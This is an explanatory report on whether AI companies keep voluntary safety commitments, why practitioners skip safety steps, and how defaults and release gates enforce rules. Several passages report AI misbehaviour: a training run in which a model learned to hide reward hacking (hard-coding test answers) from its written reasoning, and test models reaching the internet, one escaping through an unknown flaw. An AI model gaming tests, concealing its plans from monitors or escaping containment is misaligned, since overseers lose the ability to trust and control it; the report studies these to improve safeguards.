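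Small developers may not have staff available to build a filter or run a sandbox. Free code helps, and the Engineering Playbook is meant to be usable even by a single researcher. France's AI evaluation institute advises teams with few resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Open-weight developers also have less room for error, because they can't make users install a later fix.

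A safety practice can be cheap and still be hard for small developers to adopt. The filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* study cost little compared with training, but it had to happen before the model learned the material. Most small developers adapt a model that a larger company has already trained, so it is too late for them to filter its training data. Their practical option is to build on a model trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues released theirs, but those models have 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3, and the researchers did not train them to compete with the best models of their own size.

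## Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety promises?

Outsiders often have only a developer's own announcement as evidence that it has adopted a safety practice. The most thorough test of such promises covers eight commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to protect model weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models can do. The White House set no penalties for breaking these commitments and appointed nobody to check compliance.

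In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on whether public evidence showed them keeping these promises. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

### Thirty questions for 16 companies

Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the original text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, has four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

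The researchers used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
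|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red teaming) | 35% |
| Help meet society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 34% |
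| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues give two averages for protecting model weights because they score Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero in one part of the paper and at 100 percent in another. With Palantir at zero, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment.

The 92 percent score for marking AI-generated content overstates how well companies did. Fourteen companies got full scores, many of them because they made no audio or image models and had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9 percent. Marking accounts for 4 of the 30 indicators, so a company that made only text models automatically scored at least 13 percent, which was Apple's entire score. Every company also passed two other indicators, one for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute and one for describing its models' capabilities,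 which companies do anyway to sell their models.

The indicators that few companies passed are more informative. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. They were also the only two to show that they had red-teamed their models for every type of risk the commitment lists. No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

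### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept that part of its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or it may have kept it without saying so. For example, companies had promised to include AI systems in their bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. Salesforce cites its programme but doesn't specify whether it covers AI systems, so it scored zero.

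Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Secrecy can also be sensible, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. And a company may not be free to disclose what it has told a government in confidence.

In some cases, the promise may not have applied. The July 2023 version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best at the time. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, which may not always have met those conditions. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

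Still, at least one company passed each of the three indicators on protecting weights, which suggests that other companies could publish useful information without helping thieves.

A pass can also be misleading, because the researchers gave credit for steps towards a promise even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta received a passing score on child protection because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also had no scores from before the companies signed, so they could not tell how many of these practices the companies would have adopted anyway.

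### Why do Frontier Model Forum members score higher?

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 scored highest, averaging 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten. Members may have learned from each other, and the Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments.

But the members had other advantages. All six signed in July 2023, so they had slightly longer to act, and the commitments fit their business better because they train advanced models themselves. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum only in May 2024, about seven months before the researchers' cut-off date, which left little time for membership to change what they did. The scoring also accounts for about 3 of the 34 percentage points in the gap, because one of the 30 indicators is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information on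 risks, and the researchers awarded it largely for membership of the Frontier Model Forum.

Inflection, the only July 2023 signatory outside the Forum, scored 37 percent, about the same as several companies that signed later. This is weak evidence that membership matters more than signing early, because Inflection is only one company and Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024. The study is good evidence that Forum members document their safety work better than other companies, but it only weakly supports the idea that joining the Forum makes a company more careful.

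### Who published a framework after Seoul?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made a promise that is easier to check. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten of the 16 original signatories appear on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) do not. In 2026, well after the deadline, Z.ai co-wrote the framework for open-weight models described earlier.

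Companies published many of the frameworks close to the deadline or after it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least 12. xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit, but its finished framework was late and is dated 20 August 2025.

Besides publishing a framework, the Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere and Naver, though a company can define a threshold in other ways. In its framework, xAI sets thresholds based on benchmark scores but also states that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

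### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers much more than promises. Independent experts grade companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Z.ai) each got a D or lower.

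The institute also compared the companies' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice, a comparison more useful than the grades for judging promises. It found no mention of internal or external audits in Meta's and xAI's frameworks, and no body at xAI responsible for overseeing risk management. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made some commitment to inform governments about dangerous models.

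A company can get a low grade without breaking a promise, since one that promised nothing can still get a D. The grades also depend on the reviewers' judgement and on what companies disclose. The institute found no public safety framework at Z.ai, but it recorded that the company has a written policy of informing a regulator when a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. A company that had the same policy but did not disclose it would look worse. The comparison is also about a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that the institute examined.

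### Three disputed promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and published a short one about three weeks later. In 2023 it had promised to publish reports on its new models' capabilities and limitations, which "should include the safety evaluations conducted". Critics accused Google of breaking this promise, and 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing it of breaking its Seoul commitments as well. Google replied that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety and that it was keeping its public commitments.

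The 2023 commitment covers all public releases, including experimental ones, but sets no deadline for reporting. Google can therefore argue that it kept the promise, even though the model card appeared three weeks after people began using the model. It could not make that argument if the commitment had required reporting on the day of release. Google had scored 86 percent for public reporting in the study by Wang and colleagues, whose evidence ended three months earlier, so a good score did not guarantee prompt reporting on the next model.

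Wang and colleagues disagreed with Meta about what counts as sharing information. Companies had promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Meta said it had done this by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues counted only information beyond what a company makes public. Meta still passed three of the four indicators on information sharing and failed only the one on sharing with governments.

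The wording partly supports Meta's reading. Governments can read published reports, and a promise to "work toward" something doesn't require any particular result. But a company would rarely publish a working method for defeating its own safeguards. Other developers need that kind of information to protect their models, so Meta's reading would leave out much of what makes the promise valuable.

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said it would have to pause training temporarily if its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to follow its own safety procedures. It later dropped this pledge, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. Critics saw the withdrawal as a retreat under commercial pressure.

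Anthropic says it never faced the situation that would have required a pause, so it did not break the pledge. But companies make such pledges so that others can rely on them when they become hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before that could happen. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

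In the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can raise them without breaking the promise.

### Have the newer promises improved?

Wang and colleagues used their study to propose three tests for future commitments. A commitment should be precise, stating a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. It should target particular companies or a particular kind of business, such as those that train models. And the public should be able to verify it. Companies have since made two new sets of promises, one in Washington and one in Britain.

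On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. Finally, an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

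The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October and agreed on dates with the companies in early December, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
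| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

The British promises are much broader. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, published ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI leaders in September. Under the principles, according to the Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits should be shared fairly, and humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. Developers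 should also make models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

| Test | White House commitments, 2023 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise? | Mostly not | Partly: clear dates, but no measure of a good audit | No |
| Targeted? | No: much the same duties for 16 very different companies | Mostly: aimed at developers of frontier models | No |
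| Publicly verifiable? | Only the promise to report publicly | Partly: the first steps, but not necessarily the auditors' findings | No |

The Joint Commitment is more precise than the 2023 promises because a company either has or has not hired an auditor by 31 December. But as Stan points out, the companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could also meet the hiring deadline by engaging an auditor for a very limited review. The companies write the minimum standards for their own controls, and a company that fails to hold the board meeting could still say it had aimed to.

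The Joint Commitment also includes new obligations for some signatories. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of audits in Meta's and xAI's frameworks. Both companies have now agreed to hire auditors. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety and security, so the fourth layer may change less there. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign the new one.

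It is unclear whom the Dumfries House Principles bind. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that staff from companies including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped develop the principles, but does not call the companies signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes several of them as signatories. The foundation says that it did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system, and that the principles are meant to help people ask the right questions. It would therefore be unfair to criticise them for failing as a technical standard, but they should not count as evidence that companies have accepted new duties.

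Neither document has penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", but that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the commitment was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but sees open questions.

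Without penalties, the main pressure on a company comes from people who can show that it has broken its promises. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that critics could later quote the Dumfries House Principles back at the companies. It is easier to show that a company has missed a dated task, such as appointing an auditor by 1 January, than that it has fallen short of a broad value such as prudence.

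Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they have done about each part of it. For the Joint Commitment, the report would be due on 29 March 2027. None of the five agreed steps requires such a report or the publication of an auditor's findings, but companies could publish both without waiting for the White House. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers copy it. The page gives only Anthropic's own account, but it contains specific claims that critics can check.

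## Why do the people who build AI systems often not apply the rules?

A company can keep a safety promise only if the people who build, test and release its AI systems do what the promise requires. These practitioners include engineers, researchers and product managers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies cover "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar aims. Practitioners know much more about this work than they did in 2019, but many still lack the training, time or backing to do it well.

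### What 161 studies found

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Later studies found much wider awareness. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different groups of people, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

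Companies have also become better organised. Fairness testing, which checks whether a system's results differ systematically between groups of people, used to depend on individual enthusiasts. In one early study, developers discovered possible biases "by happenstance". Since 2023, researchers have described in-house testing procedures, specialist jobs, and performance targets that include good documentation for some employees. Many practitioners now use free fairness-testing software that few participants in the early studies had heard of.

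The same studies also report three persistent barriers.

| Barrier | Studies that report it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little knowledge or training | More than 120 (about 75%) | Staff use a fairness tool without understanding its measures |
| Too little support from the organisation | More than 120 (about 75%) | A team has too little time to test a system properly |
| Rules and tools that fit daily work poorly | More than 100 (about 62%) | A company policy doesn't translate into engineering steps |

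Each percentage is the share of studies that reported a barrier, not the share of practitioners who face it. A study in which a few interviewees complained about deadlines could count as much as one in which everybody did.

The studies' methods also limit the evidence. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and ran controlled experiments in only two. Interviews can show what people believe is stopping them, but an interviewee may find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit a mistake. With so few experiments, it is also hard to tell whether removing a barrier would change what people do.

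Most participants work in Western countries, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues give two conflicting figures for American participation, 130 of the 161 studies and about 38 percent. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they reviewed.

Most of the studies also concern older, predictive machine learning. The reviewers are unsure how far the findings apply to generative AI, and they say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The review is therefore good evidence that these barriers are widespread in the technology industry, but weak evidence about frontier developers.

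### Does reading the rules change what developers do?

One simple remedy would be to show people the rules. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. The ACM intends its code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making".

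The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others were told that it was based on the ACM code of ethics, and they saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. All participants then read 11 scenarios based on real dilemmas, and for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

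The ACM code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled a dispute in which an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took the company's software code home. Participants could download data to a personal drive and work from home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84 percent chose to stay late, both with and without the ACM code.

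Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43 percent) said they would build test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38 percent) who had not.

Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the researchers' university, that keeping the code up to date was admirable, but that the team could not find any effect on developers' decisions. With about 50 professionals in each group, though, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points. If the code had changed the mind of one developer in ten, the researchers would probably have missed it.

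The control group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the text of the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. It cannot show what would happen in a company that never mentions ethics. It measured what people said they would do after a single reading, with no training, no colleagues and no penalty for ignoring the code. The ACM code also consists of broad principles, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a specific instruction such as "check that this machine is offline". Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

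In a side result that may be more encouraging, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would build the test-evading software. Students who didn't mention the story were significantly more willing to build it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases might influence them more than a code does. But the researchers did not choose at random who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

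The researchers used a questionnaire because people in their pilot interviews did not openly discuss their own ethical decisions. The same reluctance may have affected the many interview studies in the review by Deng and colleagues.

### Not knowing the rule, or not knowing how to apply it

Practitioners may skip a safety step because they don't know about it, don't know how to do it, have no time or reward for doing it, lack the power to insist on it, or make a mistake. Several of these causes can apply at once, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

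Professionals often do not know the rules. Only 39 of the 105 in the ACM experiment had heard of the organisation and knew it had a code. Laws and company policies seem to raise awareness. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, European practitioners often said they had learned about privacy and security through the EU's data protection law, while many in the United States and Britain first heard of responsible AI when their employer introduced a policy.

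Practitioners' awareness has grown since 2019, but the other barriers remain. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) cites earlier research in which knowing the principles did not by itself change what practitioners did.

Applying a rule can require knowledge that the rule doesn't supply. Suppose a company tells an engineer to make sure a hiring model is fair to women. The engineer might delete people's sex from the data, as participants in a 2022 study by Deng and others did when they tried to remove this kind of bias. That often fails because other details, such as a career break or membership of a women's sports team, can reveal a person's sex, so the model may still discriminate.

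Software can make such mistakes look more credible. Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding which ones suited their system, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. An inspector who saw only the report might conclude that the team had followed the rule. Generative AI makes fairness harder to assess because a chatbot can produce an almost unlimited range of answers, and it is often unclear which groups of people they affect.

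For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51. They concluded that AI developers lack working procedures for turning ethical guidelines into engineering decisions. The sample was small, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and about half of the survey respondents worked in software development rather than AI. But their conclusion agrees with Bughin's survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, described by Deng and colleagues. Bughin found that companies had trouble using published guidelines because these did not correspond to particular stages of development.

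### Deadlines and rewards

Practitioners who know what to do may still have good personal reasons not to do it. In many of the studies in the review, responsible AI staff had to work within schedules and budgets set by the teams building the model or product. Some said they could therefore test for bias only superficially, though they knew how to test more deeply. Companies also tended to assign engineers to the main product first, which left few people for safety and fairness work.

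These pressures affect both who does the work and how well they do it. Practitioners described colleagues who avoided responsible AI work because other projects had more resources, and those who stayed often took on extra duties and burned out. Start-ups had even more difficulty. Their staff often saw the value of testing for bias, but the companies were struggling to survive and had no separate team to do it.

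Commercial priorities can also change the purpose of a practice. Kallina and colleagues examined 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations. The documents recommend involving outsiders in AI development to anticipate risks, give affected people more power and let the public scrutinise the work. The researchers then surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten of them. They found that companies consulted people outside the development team, but mainly to serve customers better or comply with rules. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had consulted "stakeholders" without consulting the people its system might harm.

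The survey has weaknesses. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and relied partly on respondents' own statements that they worked in AI. Still, the finding fits the incentives described earlier. A company gains from learning what its customers want, while learning about harm to outsiders may only give it a reason to delay a product.

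### Who can stop a release?

An engineer who finds a problem usually has to persuade someone else to act on it. Software engineers at Volkswagen objected to the company's test-evading software, but they raised their concerns with management and not the authorities. The cars went on sale anyway, and the affair had cost the company about $30 billion by 2017.

AI practitioners report milder versions of the same problem. They say managers often resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. In one early study, organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of searching for harmful bias. Some companies have created review boards, but Deng and colleagues found that these remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) cites research showing that ethics specialists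 are often only partly connected to a company's central decisions, and that some members of a development team are much freer to criticise than others.

At frontier developers, senior managers usually decide whether to stop a release, as they do under OpenAI's framework. This makes somebody clearly responsible for the decision, but it also lets people who have to think about revenue and competitors overrule those who know a risk in the most detail.

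### What departing safety staff have said

Little research has been done inside frontier developers, so some of the best-known evidence of pressure there comes from former employees. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

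Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then published a longer statement in which he and Altman defended OpenAI's record and accepted that meeting its safety bar might delay releases.

Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers, left OpenAI in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The company said it supported his decision to continue his policy research elsewhere. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did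 not name a decision or a rule that anyone had broken.

These people had seen the companies from the inside, and Leike's complaint was about computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Their statements also do not show that an engineer skipped a particular test because of a deadline.

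Some critics may also have kept quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. So if a company's former staff haven't complained publicly, that is only weak evidence that they had no complaints.

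### Plain error

Staff sometimes accidentally break company rules they agree with. Two cases from 2026 show how this can happen even at developers with large safety teams.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, often with the help of other software, to see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. If they penalise the model for what it writes there, it may learn to stop mentioning its bad plans while still carrying them out. Google therefore avoids such penalties. But *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google used a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning.

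These shortcuts are called reward hacking, which means that a model earns a good score without properly doing its task. For instance, it might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements from the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Over the course of training | Change |
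|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the first figure is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google had fixed the visibility of the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

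Google analysed this small run to estimate what such a penalty does. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how strong the effect would be in one. An engineer who watched only how often the model wrote about hacking in its reasoning would have seen a 61 percent fall, and might have missed the error and concluded that training was going well.

The other case is the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that left cybersecurity tests connected to the internet. When two organisations share a task, each can easily assume the other has done it. The prompts may have made this worse, because anyone who read in them that the models had no internet access could have taken that as confirmation.

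Neither mistake had much to do with a lack of commitment, and reading an ethics code would probably not have prevented either. Irregular's short deadlines may have contributed to the second mistake, but Anthropic attributes it to the misunderstanding.

### Are the rules themselves at fault?

Some researchers think the main problem is that responsible practice depends too much on the situation to be set out in general rules. They think the explanations above miss this because they all assume that the rules are sound and that something stops people from following them.

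*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes of conduct fail at their main purpose, which is to guide engineers who are unsure what to do. It cites the ACM experiment as evidence. The result fits this argument, because a code can't change a decision if it doesn't indicate which option is better. But the result would also fit if the code were clear and the participants ignored it, so the experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

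Do-Ngoc and Carmel studied a field where indifference and commercial pressure are less plausible reasons for not applying the rules. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems to combat human trafficking, including police officers, researchers, and people from companies and groups that support survivors. Almost everyone in this field wants to prevent exploitation, yet they disagree about what responsible AI requires. An investigator may put detecting crimes and gathering evidence first, while someone who supports survivors is more concerned with keeping people safe and avoiding further harm.

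Some of the most important ethical decisions in building AI systems look like technical ones. A developer might train a model to spot trafficking in online escort advertisements, but many of the supposed signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Some proposed signs of forced labour also appear in ordinary job advertisements aimed at migrants. When developers choose which features count as warning signs, they are also deciding who may come under police suspicion. A rule to "be fair" doesn't help them much with that choice, and they may not realise that it applies.

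According to Do-Ngoc and Carmel, a concern has to get through several stages before it affects a system. Someone has to recognise it as an ethical problem, judge it important, be able to act on it, and get the result built into the software or the way people use it. People's professions and employers influence each stage, so even a sincere commitment can fail to affect the system. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore object to the common phrase "the gap between principle and practice", which implies that principles are finished instructions that people only have to carry out.

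This is a good description of how judgement works in a difficult field, but 14 interviews can't show how common the problem is. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found 11 of the participants through professional contacts or referrals from other interviewees, and they picked a subject where people disagree unusually strongly about what counts as harm.

Their argument is most convincing for broad values such as fairness, but it also applies to some technical rules. AISI had a reason to allow internet access in its cyber tests, so a flat ban might have been the wrong rule there. The argument explains the errors at Google and Anthropic much less well. Google had decided not to penalise its models' written reasoning, and Anthropic and Irregular had decided that the machines should be offline. In both cases the staff already agreed on what should happen, so they did not need a better understanding of the context.

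## What gets a safety rule followed in daily work?

To prevent accidents like those at Google and Anthropic, a company can set up its tools so that people follow a rule without thinking about it, or so that work stops when someone breaks it. Urging people to care more does little to prevent them. Where software can't do this, people have to remember the rule, notice when it is broken and object. Checklists, training, independent reviewers and protected reporting channels can help them.

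### Defaults and gates

A default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it. Suppose a company's test machines start with internet access. If an engineer forgets to switch it off, the test runs normally and the engineer may never discover the mistake. If the machines start offline and an engineer forgets to request access, the test can't download its tools and the engineer finds out within minutes. People forget just as often with either default, but the mistake is harmless when the machines start offline.

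People tend to keep a default even when a lot is at stake. Madrian and Shea reported in 2001 that when an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, participation rose from 49 to 86 percent, although employees were free to choose under either system. Savers aren't under deadline pressure to change the default, but an engineer whose test would run faster with internet access may be. A default is therefore better at keeping people from forgetting a safety rule than at keeping them from breaking it under pressure.

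A gate is a step that blocks work until a check passes. Software teams commonly use gates to block new code until automated tests pass, and a release gate does the same for the launch of a model or product. An engineer in a hurry can skip a written rule by doing nothing, but bypassing a gate takes deliberate effort and usually leaves a record.

The check also has to measure the right thing. In Google's faulty training run, the model wrote less about hacking while signs of hacking in its solutions increased. A check of the written reasoning alone would have passed that model.

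### The isolation rule as a gate

Anthropic tells outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the test machine has no route to the internet, but a tester could forget. A developer could enforce this with a program that withholds the model's access key until the check passes. The design below is illustrative, though several of its parts come from guidance published in 2026.

Just before each run, the program tries to reach several outside addresses from inside the test machine, both directly and through any internal server the machine can use, such as one for installing software packages. Every attempt must fail. The program also compares the machine's permitted connections with an approved list and makes a harmless forbidden request to see whether the monitoring raises an alarm. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures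 and using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. The key would therefore expire after a few hours, and a long test would have to pass the check again.

An infrastructure engineer signs the result, rather than the researcher waiting for the data. If an outside company runs the test, one person from each organisation signs, because Anthropic and Irregular each failed to verify the connection they shared. The signatories check what the program can't, such as whether the approved list still makes sense for a more capable model. They would also confirm that someone had done the threat modelling the Australian guidance calls for, which here means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access.

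If any attempt to reach the internet succeeds, the program withholds the key and alerts the infrastructure team, who must fix the fault and run the whole check again. If a connection appears during a test, the system stops the agents, revokes the key and saves the logs. Staff then treat the event as an incident until they have read the transcripts.

Some tests need the internet. The head of security could grant an exception, but the manager whose deadline depends on the test could not. Staff would explain in the request why the test needs a connection, which addresses it will use and who will watch the run, and the permission would end with the test. The company should also count its exceptions. If staff request one for half of all tests, either the rule is badly designed or people have learned to work around it.

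This gate would probably have caught the problem at Anthropic and Irregular, whose machines were simply online. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, citing the Associated Press, reports that a misconfiguration in an Irregular test let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service. The gate might have caught that too. But it might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. It would also have let the UK AI Security Institute's tests go ahead, because the institute had approved their internet access.

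### Do checklists work?

Many safety steps require judgement that a program can't supply, and a checklist can at least remind people to exercise it. In 2020 Madaio and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, designed a checklist for AI fairness with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. It covers a product from the first idea to launch and later changes. At each stage, the product team looks for possible harms to different groups of people and, if it can't reduce a harm, writes down why.

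The practitioners whom Madaio and colleagues consulted thought a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process, and give people who already cared about fairness something to point to when they asked for time. They also feared that colleagues would tick the boxes without doing the work. The study did not test whether teams that used the checklist built fairer systems, and Deng and colleagues found that such tests are rare.

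The evidence for surgery is much better. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. According to *Implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist in Switzerland*, the team confirms the patient's identity, the site of the operation, any allergies and the expected blood loss before giving the anaesthetic. Later items include giving antibiotics on time and counting the instruments.

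Two large studies of this checklist (Haynes and colleagues, 2009; Urbach and colleagues, 2014) reached different results. Both compared operations in the same hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced, without a control group.

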